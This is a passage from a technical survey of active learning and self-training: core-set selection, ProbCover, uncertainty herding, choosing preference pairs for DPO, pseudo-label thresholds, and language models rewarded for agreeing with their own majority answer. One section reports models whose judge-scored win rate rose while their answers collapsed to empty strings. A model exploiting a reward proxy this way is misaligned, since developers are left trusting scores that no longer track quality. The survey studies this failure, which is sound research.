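Δ is the distance between two images in the network's last internal layer before its output. For each image in the pool, the inner minimum finds the distance to the nearest labelled image, and the outer maximum takes the largest of these distances. Choosing which images to label so that this largest distance is as small as possible is called the k-centre problem. The same problem arises when a city places a fixed number of fire stations to make the longest drive to any house as short as possible. No efficient exact method is known, but a greedy algorithm that repeatedly requests a label for the image furthest from its nearest labelled image keeps the largest distance to at most twice the smallest possible. A slower solver improved accuracy slightly.

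Sener and Savarese prove that a small radius limits the average loss over the pool. With probability at least 1 − γ,

average loss ≤ δ·(λ₁ + λ₂·M·C) + √(M²·ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here M is the largest possible loss, C the number of classes and n the size of the pool. The proof assumes that the loss changes by at most λ₁ per unit of distance, that the probability of each class changes by at most λ₂, and that the trained network has zero loss on every labelled image. If an unlabelled image lies within δ of a labelled one and shares its label, its loss is at most λ₁δ. The chance that the labels differ adds at most λ₂δMC on average, because class probabilities change slowly. The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

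The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so a new label improves it only by reducing the radius. Sener and Savarese concede that zero training loss is not entirely realistic, and they trained with a different loss from the one in their proof. A bigger weakness is that the bound describes the worst case. If δ is large, the right-hand side exceeds M and the bound rules nothing out. Even when the bound is informative, lowering it need not lower the loss.

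In experiments, core-set selection beat random choice and every other method on images of house numbers (SVHN) and on small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Its advantage was smaller with 100 classes, as the factor C would suggest.

### An outlier that shrinks the radius

Suppose a pool of 100 images lies on a plane, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest labelled one.

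| Images | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 45 | within 1 of (0, 0) |
| Dogs | 45 | within 1 of (6, 0) |
| Foxes | 9 | within 1 of (6, 5) |
| A blurred cat | 1 | (0, −12) |

The learner has labels for the cat and the dog at the centres of their groups. The classifier labels all nine foxes as dogs. The blurred cat is the farthest image from any labelled one, at a distance of 12, so the covering radius is 12. The learner can request one more label.

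| Third label | Covering radius | Images within 2 of a label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | about 6 | 91% | 9% |
| Central fox | 12 | 99% | 0% |

The greedy algorithm picks the blurred cat, which halves the radius but corrects no mistakes, because the classifier already labelled that image correctly. An exact solver would have the same problem even if it could choose all three images to label from scratch. To bring the radius below 11, it must label the blurred cat, which leaves two labels for three kinds of animal.

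To allow for outliers, Sener and Savarese let their solver leave one image in 10,000 uncovered. That is five images in a pool of 50,000, so the allowance helps only if outliers are that rare.

### ProbCover

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, reverse the problem. Their method, ProbCover, fixes the radius δ and chooses labels so that as much of the pool as possible lies within δ of one. For the nearest-neighbour classifier they prove

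error rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Coverage is the share of inputs within δ of a labelled input. Purity is the share of inputs whose neighbours within δ all belong to the same class as the input itself. If the classifier gets an input wrong, either no labelled input lies within δ of it or the nearest one belongs to a different class. The first case counts against coverage and the second against purity, so the error rate is at most (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

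In the example, purity is 100% at a radius of 2. The bound is 9% after labelling the blurred cat and 1% after labelling the fox, close to the true error rates of 9% and 0%. At a radius of 6, most cats and dogs have neighbours of another class, so almost any error rate would satisfy the bound. Core-set selection requires full coverage, which makes sense once there are enough labels to achieve it with a small radius.

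ProbCover also works greedily. It repeatedly picks the input with the most uncovered neighbours and marks those neighbours as covered, which guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable coverage. To set the radius without labels, Yehuda and colleagues group the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, treat each cluster as a class, and take the largest radius that keeps estimated purity at 95%. If two classes fall into one cluster, this estimate will be too high.

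In tests with very few labels, about one per class in each round, the method beat random choice and the other selection methods on several image collections, including when the classifier also learned from the unlabelled images.

### Where coverage and accuracy part

All of this assumes that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. Yehuda and colleagues measured distances in the embedding, or internal representation, of a network trained on the images without labels. ProbCover's results dropped markedly when they measured distances between raw pixel values instead. Two photographs can have similar colours but show different things, so a set chosen to cover the pool by pixel values may represent its subjects poorly.

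Rare classes cause a different problem, because an outlier and the only example of a rare class look the same until someone labels them. Core-set selection will find both. ProbCover favours dense regions and leaves both until late, so with only two labels in the example it would skip the foxes. Coverage of 91% would look reassuring, but every fox would be in the uncovered 9%. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) warns that in unbalanced data a selection rule can systematically ignore some categories.

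The best rule also changes with the number of labels. Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover with core-set selection on CIFAR-10 at three budgets. ProbCover did better when choosing the first 100 labels. When each method added 1,000 labels to 1,000 randomly chosen ones, only ProbCover clearly beat random choice. When each added 5,000 to 5,000, core-set selection beat random choice and ProbCover did worst. A developer rarely knows in advance which situation applies, because it depends on the data and the network.

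### Uncertainty herding

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, designed a single rule to handle all budgets. It scores a set S of labelled images by

score(S) = (1/N) · Σ U(x_n) · max_{x′ in S} exp(−d(x_n, x′)² / w²)

N is the size of the pool, U is the classifier's uncertainty about an image, and d is the distance between two images in a fixed embedding. The exponential replaces ProbCover's sharp boundary with a gradual decline. With w = 2, a labelled image counts as 0.78 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and almost nothing at distance 5. At each step the learner picks the image that raises the score most, which tends to be one near many others with high uncertainty.

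Two adjustments shift the rule from coverage to uncertainty as labels accumulate. The first rescales the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on held-back labelled images. A classifier trained on few labels is usually poor, so after rescaling its confidence is low for nearly every image, U is almost constant, and only coverage matters. The second sets w to the smallest distance between any two labelled images. As this distance shrinks towards zero, each image covers only itself, and the rule becomes uncertainty sampling.

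Bae and colleagues compared the methods on five image collections. This table gives the average difference in accuracy from random choice, in percentage points, for two of the methods. Margin is a form of uncertainty sampling that picks images whose two most probable classes are nearly tied. MaxHerding is the same coverage score without U.

| Method | CIFAR-100, few labels | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, many | ImageNet, few | ImageNet, many |
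|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Core-set | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 | −6.6 | −12 |
| MaxHerding | +4.1 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty herding | +5.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

Uncertainty herding beat random choice in all 13 combinations of collection and budget, by 0.8 to 11.2 points, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest. Without the two adjustments, it did slightly worse than MaxHerding at small and medium budgets and worse than margin sampling at large ones, so the adjustments account for much of its success.

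Core-set selection did worse than random choice in all 13 combinations, which conflicts with Sener and Savarese's results and with Yehuda and colleagues' result at 5,000 labels. Bae and colleagues used the greedy algorithm and, for CIFAR, a different network from Sener and Savarese's. The algorithm is unlikely to fully explain the conflict, because Sener and Savarese's greedy version also beat random choice.

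### Choosing preference pairs for a language model

When developers train language models on preferences, an input is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which answer is better. Active preference learning chooses which pairs to label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on them. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO defines an implicit reward

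r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where β is a setting, and for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ it minimises

loss = ln(1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

At the start of training, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In online DPO, the model being trained writes the answers, so the pool of answers changes as the model changes.

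*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a two-stage selection rule for online DPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt. The rule first keeps the prompts with the highest estimated entropy, which is the average of −ln π(y|x) over those answers. Among the answer pairs for these prompts, it then requests labels for the ones with the largest gap in implicit reward. The baseline draws the same number of pairs at random.

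The second stage favours pairs on which the model already has a strong preference. The weight DPO gives a pair's gradient depends on whether the label matches that preference. If the model's implicit rewards for the two responses differ by 2, the weight is 0.12 when the label matches and 0.88 when it doesn't, compared with 0.5 when the rewards are equal. By this measure, pairs with large gaps get more weight on average than ties only if labels contradict the model's strong preferences more than half the time.

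Oh and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with 10,000 examples each. Other models acted as judges in place of people: DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. As a check, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

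They ran most combinations three times. The averages below include cases that favour each method.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.64 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.49 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
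| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.79 | 0.97 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.44 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Selection gave no consistent gain over random choice. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With selection, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9.

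The win rate was an unreliable measure of model quality. With DeBERTa as the judge on harmlessness, it could exceed 0.9 while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. When asked what naphthalene does, one Llama model replied with a remark about a rigged election. In a run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had passed 0.70. An empty answer contains nothing harmful, which may be why the safety judge scored it higher.

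Gemma-2B on harmlessness is the main exception. Random choice led to average benchmark losses of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa, while selection kept accuracy almost unchanged. The random runs had standard deviations of 16 and 14 points because only some of them collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may filter out the pairs that trigger collapse in fragile models.

Their results on instructions make this protective effect doubtful. Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa lost 9.4 points on average with selection and gained 1.1 with random choice, while Gemma-2B under Skywork lost more than 9 points with either method. The effect is therefore at best specific to certain tasks and judges, and three runs are too few to compare how often rare collapses occur.

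The negative result covers one selection rule and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues did not test coverage rules or uncertainty herding on preference pairs, and they leave open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more would behave the same way.

Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, studied a related task, choosing a worked example to put in a model's prompt. They scored about 1,000 candidate examples per data set using simple statistics of the model's internal activity, such as its average strength. The scores correlated only weakly with how much an example helped, with a rank correlation of at most 0.33 in absolute value. On one set of science questions, no score ever picked out the best example.

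### Studies in which selection beat random choice

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) obtained large gains from a more varied pool. Thirty language models from 12 families each answered every prompt. A separate reward model, trained on the labels collected so far, estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of the paper's two new rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible quality gap, given these estimates. The other, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random quality score for each answer from its estimated range and pairs the highest with the lowest. A large language model then labels the pair.

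They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the resulting pairs and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. Random pairs raised the average by 4.6 points, DeltaUCB by 12.0 and DRTS by 12.7. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules worked better than training on 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general answer quality, where DRTS gained 25.9 points and random choice 7.7. On grade-school mathematics, DRTS gained 5.5 points and random choice 2.4.

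These gains came from a clear difference in quality between the paired answers, which helped DPO, and not from uncertainty alone. A rule that picked the pairs with the most uncertain comparison raised the average by only 1.6 points, less than random choice. Two rules designed to find the best answers raised it by 1.6 and 2.3 points, because they often paired two strong answers, which gives the model little contrast to learn from. Always pairing the answers of a large and a small Qwen model, and assuming the large model's answer is better, raised it by 13.7 points without any labels.

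The ranking changed when Melikidze and colleagues used the same pairs to train a new reward model. The Qwen pairs did much worse than random ones, probably because they all came from the same two models. The most-uncertain rule did slightly better than random choice, but the difference was within the margin of noise. The value of a pair therefore depends on what the developer trains with it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistently higher reward-model accuracy than earlier methods, a measure Oh and colleagues did not use.

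DeltaUCB and the rule from Oh and colleagues both look for large gaps, but they estimate them differently. Oh and colleagues took the gap from the model in training. Its answers all came from one source, and its strong preferences mostly reflect what it has already learned. For DeltaUCB, Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model and answers from 30 models of very different ability, so large gaps were available and the labels were likely to be reliable. This probably explains much of the disagreement, although neither team tried the other's rule. Generating 30 answers per prompt takes more computing but reduces the number of labels needed, which is worthwhile when labels cost more than computing.

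A varied pool may not be essential. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write all the candidate answers itself and used an ensemble of reward estimates to guide the choice of pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. That comparison overstates the effect of selection, because the conventional system collected all its pairs from the starting model, while theirs updated the model after every 64 prompts. They also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the sudden drops in performance seen in earlier online methods. The fair baseline for selection is their own online version that picks two of 16 answers at random for labelling. A reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences and computed the final win rates, so these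 results rest on the kind of measure that rose in Oh and colleagues' experiments while the answers disappeared.

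## Image classifiers trained on their own confident predictions

When labels cost too much, a developer can let the model write them. Language models now do this by majority vote among their own answers, but researchers have studied the practice for much longer in classifiers. They call it self-training, and it works like this:

1. Train a classifier on a small set of images with gold labels.
2. Run it on a large set of unlabelled images. For each one, record the most probable class and its probability, which serves as the model's confidence.
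3. Keep the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold and treat them as pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain on the gold labels and pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

The idea of training a classifier on its own predictions dates from the 1960s. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied it to deep neural networks, the first such use in computer vision according to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024). Lee used no confidence threshold and recomputed the pseudo-labels every time the network's weights changed. Because early predictions are often wrong, Lee excluded the pseudo-labels from training at first, then gradually increased their influence. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adding the unlabelled digits cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 gold labels, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000.

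### Pseudo-labels as a penalty on entropy

A pseudo-label is the class to which a model gives the highest probability. Neural networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. This loss stays above zero until p reaches 1, so training on pseudo-labels makes the model more confident in the answers it already gives. Under the 0-or-1 loss, the model could learn nothing from its own predictions, because it makes no mistakes on them.

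A penalty on the entropy of the predictions has much the same effect. With two classes, and natural logarithms for both measures, the values are:

| Confidence | Loss on the pseudo-label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed such a penalty. Their method amounts to minimising

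J(θ) = Σ_gold −ln p_θ(y|x) + λ · Σ_unlabelled H_θ(x)

where H_θ(x) is the entropy of the prediction for x and λ sets the influence of the unlabelled data. They identify an older form of self-training as the case λ = 1, and Lee calls his own method equivalent to theirs. With hard pseudo-labels, which name a single class, the match is close but not exact. Between 50% and 60% confidence the loss on the pseudo-label falls by 0.18 and the entropy by only 0.02. Pseudo-labels push hardest where the model has least idea which class is right, which is a good reason to ignore them below some threshold.

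Training a classifier to be more confident can improve its accuracy if the classes form separate groups. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs form two dense groups with few images in between. A smooth classifier gives probabilities near 50% close to its boundary, so a boundary that cuts through the cats leaves many images with high entropy. Training can lower the total entropy by moving the boundary into the gap between the groups. This improves accuracy only if the correct label also changes at the gap. Researchers call this condition the cluster assumption.

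Lee found that pseudo-labels lowered the average entropy of a model's predictions on MNIST test images from 0.032 to 0.011. Accuracy improved too, but entropy is only a proxy for it, since a model that gave every image the same label with full confidence would have an entropy of zero.

### Confirmation bias

If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, self-training labels that image "dog", and the next round of training makes the model more confident in that label. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. In Dasgupta's four-group example, the active learner never requested labels for group B, whereas a self-training learner with the same threshold would label all of B incorrectly and train on those labels.

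Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a 13-layer network on gold labels for 10 passes through the data, then added pseudo-labels for all the other images, with no confidence threshold, and updated them after every pass. The pseudo-labels were soft, meaning they kept the network's full list of probabilities. Two extra terms in the loss penalised entropy and discouraged the network from putting every image in one class.

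The first remedy was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat", so training pushes the network less strongly towards full confidence in one class. The second was to put at least 16 gold-labelled images in every training batch of 100. With only 500 gold labels, an ordinary batch contains about one, and the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. The table gives error rates on held-out images.

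| Training method | 500 gold labels | 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without remedies | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 gold labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on the 500 gold labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%, so pseudo-labels without remedies seem to have done more harm than good. The comparison is rough, because that network had extra safeguards against overfitting. With 4,000 gold labels, even pseudo-labels without remedies gave a lower error rate than the 19.3% from gold labels alone. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels help most early in training.

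Arazo and colleagues also found that the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training, and that both remedies reduced this certainty. With both remedies in place and 500 gold labels, raising the weight of the entropy penalty from 0.4 to 2 increased the error rate from 13.7% to 25.9%. When they also weakened the term that keeps the classes balanced, the error rate reached 84%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing.

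The remedies did not work reliably on other networks. A Wide ResNet, another common design, still had an error rate of 29.5% with both of them. Adding dropout during training at a rate of 0.1 reduced the error to 14.1%, but at 0.3 the error was 30.6%. Finding the right setting takes gold labels. Arazo and colleagues compared settings on 5,000 labelled images, ten times as many as the network had for training, and Lee had used 1,000 labelled digits to choose settings for a network trained with 100.

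### Acceptance rate and label accuracy

A confidence threshold keeps out some wrong pseudo-labels but also removes correct ones. An invented example has 10,000 unlabelled images, 1,000 from each of ten classes.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 80% |
| Label accuracy | 97% | 88% |
| Correct labels | 2,910 | 7,040 |
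| Wrong labels | 90 | 960 |

Compared with the strict threshold, the loose threshold adds 4,130 correct labels and 870 wrong ones. If the errors are spread evenly, 88% of the accepted images in every class still have the right label, and the extra correct labels may well be worth the extra errors. If instead the loose threshold accepts all 1,000 cats and all 960 errors are cats labelled "dog", only 40 cats have the right label, and a classifier that fits these labels will call almost every cat a dog. Under the strict threshold, if 300 cats are accepted and all 90 errors are among them, 210 still have the right label. Overall label accuracy is the same whether the errors are spread out or concentrated in one class, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

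*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly shifted or flipped and one heavily distorted. If the model's confidence on the first version reaches 95%, the threshold for every class, its answer becomes the pseudo-label for the second. The distorted version is harder to classify, so the model can learn something from a label it produced itself. When Sohn and colleagues made only light changes to both versions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

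With 40 gold labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an average error rate of 11.4%, compared with 64.5% for a model trained on the gold labels alone. With 250 gold labels, the error rates were 5.1% and 41.9%. When there were very few gold labels, it mattered a great deal which images were labelled. In a test with one labelled image per class, the model reached a median accuracy of 78% when those images were the most typical examples, but only 10%, no better than chance, when they were outliers.

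Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold, using one set of 250 gold labels. The middle two columns describe the pseudo-labels at the end of training. (The paper calls the acceptance rate the "mask rate" and describes it as the share left out, but its formula counts the images that pass.)

| Threshold | Acceptance rate | Wrong pseudo-labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
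| 75% | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

They conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity, because test error was lower at a 95% threshold than at the lowest one. Above 95%, the share of wrong labels kept falling but test error did not, although the differences are too small to interpret from a single set of labels. The table is also a weak test of quantity, because at least 92% of predictions were accepted at every threshold. A strict threshold is most limiting early in training, when few predictions pass it.

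### Thresholds that adjust during training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold so that difficult classes would not go short of examples. The natural way to set it would be to measure accuracy on gold labels for each class, but they rejected this as too slow and too wasteful of scarce labels. They used a proxy instead, the number of images the model assigns to a class with at least 95% confidence. If β is that number divided by the number for the leading class, the threshold is

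0.95 · β / (2 − β)

If a class has half as many confident predictions as the class with the most, its β is 0.5 and its threshold is 32%. The threshold rises towards 95% as its count approaches the highest count.

FlexMatch learned much faster. After 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 94.3%, against 56.4% for FixMatch, which had still not learned half the classes properly. Zhang and colleagues report these error rates:

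| Images | Gold labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 40 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1,000 | 2.0% | 6.7% |

These are the lowest error rates reached at any point in training, and a developer would need many gold labels to identify that point. Zhang and colleagues report that FlexMatch also had the best median result over the last 20 checkpoints.

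FlexMatch did worse on house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because some digits are rarer than others. A digit half as common as the most common one can never have more than about half as many confident predictions, however well the model has learned it, so the number of confident predictions is a poor proxy for learning. The rarer digit's threshold stays near 32%, which keeps letting in wrong labels.

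*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) dropped the fixed 95% threshold. Its threshold starts at one divided by the number of classes, which admits every prediction, and then follows the model's average confidence on unlabelled images. The method scales the threshold down for classes to which the model gives less total probability. A rare class still gets a lower threshold, but for a class half as common as the most common class, the threshold is about half the average confidence, which is less extreme than FlexMatch's 32%.

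Wang and colleagues also analyse how a single threshold can distort the mix of classes. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and their positions on a line follow two bell curves, with cats centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1 and dogs at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary is at 0. With no threshold, cats get 57% of the pseudo-labels. If the threshold accepts only images more than 2.9 from the boundary, a quarter of the images pass and 63% of the labels are "dog", because more of the widely scattered dogs lie that far out. In this example, raising the threshold first shrinks the "cat" majority and then produces a "dog" majority, so the formula does not always support their statement that a higher threshold makes the mix more uneven.

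Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the cut-off with a gradual weight. On a toy problem with four gold labels, they found that FixMatch threw away about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of those FlexMatch used were wrong. SoftMatch gives full weight to any prediction with above-average confidence and less to the rest, according to

weight = exp(−(confidence − μ)² / 2σ²)

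where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's recent confidence. If μ is 80% and σ is 10 points, a prediction at 70% counts for 0.61 and one at 50% for 0.01. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on images and text.

FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch all adjust to the model's own predictions, so none of them can detect the error if the model confidently mislabels cats.

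### When self-training helps

The best-known success is Google's *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019), which used 300 million unlabelled images. A teacher network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigned them pseudo-labels. A larger student network then learned from the gold labels and pseudo-labels together, while dropout and image distortions made its task harder. The student then became the teacher for the next round.

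The final network classified 88.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, 2 percentage points more than the previous best, which had needed 3.5 billion weakly labelled Instagram images. On ImageNet-A, a test of robustness, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 83.7%. The pseudo-labels cannot account for all of the gain, because the student was also larger than its teacher and trained with noise. But the scores were measured against gold labels, so the improvement is real. This teacher also started with far more gold labels than the networks that failed in Arazo and colleagues' tests.

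Theory gives no general guarantee that unlabelled data help. Grandvalet and Bengio point out that unlabelled inputs carry no information about labels unless one assumes some link between the two. Earlier work had proved that unlabelled data help for certain known distributions, and that they help less as the classes overlap more. Grandvalet and Bengio's method also assumes that, for a given input, whether it has a label does not depend on its class. Spam reports violate this assumption, because users report the spam in their inbox but don't label the good mail.

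They tested the entropy penalty on two artificial classes, each a cloud of points in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 combinations of overlap and sample size, the penalty reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 14.1%, while correct labels for every point would have reduced it to 10.4%. Most of the benefit came when the classes overlapped little. They then redrew the true boundary through the middle of both clouds, so the gap between the clouds no longer separated the classes. The penalty did almost no harm in this case, but only because they chose its weight, λ, by testing on correctly labelled points, which led them to a value close to zero.

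### Overconfidence, rare classes and unknown objects

If a model were calibrated, 95% of the predictions it made with 95% confidence would be right, and a 95% threshold would let in few errors. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) notes that modern networks are systematically overconfident and calls the theoretical case for thresholds heuristic. It derives an exact formula for the bias a threshold introduces into a later regression that uses the pseudo-labels as data. Fixed thresholds are still the main filter in confidence-based methods, according to *CoVar* (2026), which proposes judging predictions by their variance as well.

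Two recent methods set confidence thresholds using gold labels, which Zhang and colleagues thought too scarce to spare for this purpose. *DiCaP* (2025), which labels images that can belong to several classes, sets a class's threshold halfway between the model's highest and lowest confidence on gold-labelled examples of that class, so a single unusual image can shift it a long way. *ThreshGuide* (2026), which outlines organs in abdominal scans, chooses the threshold that best balances the correctness and quantity of predictions on gold-labelled scans. Both methods reuse labels the model trained on, and its confidence is probably higher on those images than on new ones. *ThreshGuide* tracks this difference for each organ and smooths its thresholds over time.

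Rare classes are still a problem, partly because the proportion of each class among the unlabelled images is unknown. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) adds pseudo-labels in controlled numbers so that the enlarged training set keeps a known mix of classes, then corrects the classifier for that mix. The mix is known only to the extent that the pseudo-labels are correct, so cats labelled "dog" would distort it. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) adjusts training using held-out gold labels with equal numbers from each class, and one of its measures is accuracy on the worst class. In the invented example, a classifier that copied the loose threshold's labels would score about 4% on this measure, so its failure would be easy to see.

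Unlabelled collections also contain images from none of the known classes. Most methods try to filter these out, often by rejecting images that the model classifies with low confidence. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) shows that when gold labels are scarce, this filter also rejects many images of known classes, and the result is significantly worse than using every unlabelled image. Its alternative is to train several models on different unlabelled images and look at where they disagree, much like query by committee. Sohn and colleagues had already found that FixMatch can work well despite images from outside the known classes, without any special filter. On STL-10, whose unlabelled images include other kinds of object, it reduced the error rate from 19.9% to 5.2% with 1,000 gold labels.

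Other methods put images from outside the known classes in an extra "unknown" class. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that difficult images of known classes can also end up there, and that training on them then works against what the model learns from the gold labels. Class imbalance makes this harder, and *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reports that methods designed for rare classes do poorly when unknown classes are also present.

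A classifier can give an unfamiliar image a less specific label instead of rejecting it or forcing it into a known class. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) arrange the classes in a tree and let a pseudo-label stand for a whole branch, so an unfamiliar beetle can be labelled as a beetle without a species. They also add a safeguard against overconfident pseudo-labels. On iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, their system matched one trained with full supervision using only 20 gold labels per class.

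## Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer

A language model solving a maths problem writes out its reasoning and ends with a number, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes as an image classifier does. The number may differ from one attempt to the next. The usual pseudo-label is the majority answer, meaning the final answer that comes up most often over many attempts, even if it comes up in fewer than half of them. Majority answers tend to be right more often than single attempts, so the model may be able to learn from them.

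### Training on the vote

In 2025, two groups made this vote the reward in reinforcement learning. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training (SRT). Both repeat the same loop:

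1. Sample n complete answers, or rollouts, to a problem from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each and take the most common one as the label.
3. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Update the model so that rewarded rollouts become more probable, and move on to new problems.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems differs only in step 2, where a gold label replaces the vote. Related methods reward the model for being confident or have it grade its own answers.

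Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times. One wrong answer comes up seven times, the correct answer five times, and four other wrong answers once each. The update depends on each attempt's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. The last two columns show what one large update would do to a toy model that has one adjustable score per answer.

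| Answer | Share before | Advantage, majority label | Advantage, gold label | Share after, majority label | Share after, gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 44% | +0.56 | −0.31 | 52% | 38% |
| Correct answer | 31% | −0.44 | +0.69 | 25% | 38% |
| Four other wrong answers | 25% | −0.44 | −0.31 | 23% | 24% |

Twelve of the 16 rollouts get the wrong reward. Only the four stray answers correctly get 0, so a wrong vote gives fewer rollouts the wrong reward when the model's mistakes are more scattered. The update also lowers the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than the leading wrong answer in a fresh set of 16 rollouts, from about 23% to about 8%.

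Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the general rule for two possible answers and three attempts. If an answer has probability p, the average push on its score is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the same result for any odd number of attempts.

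### Gains on test questions

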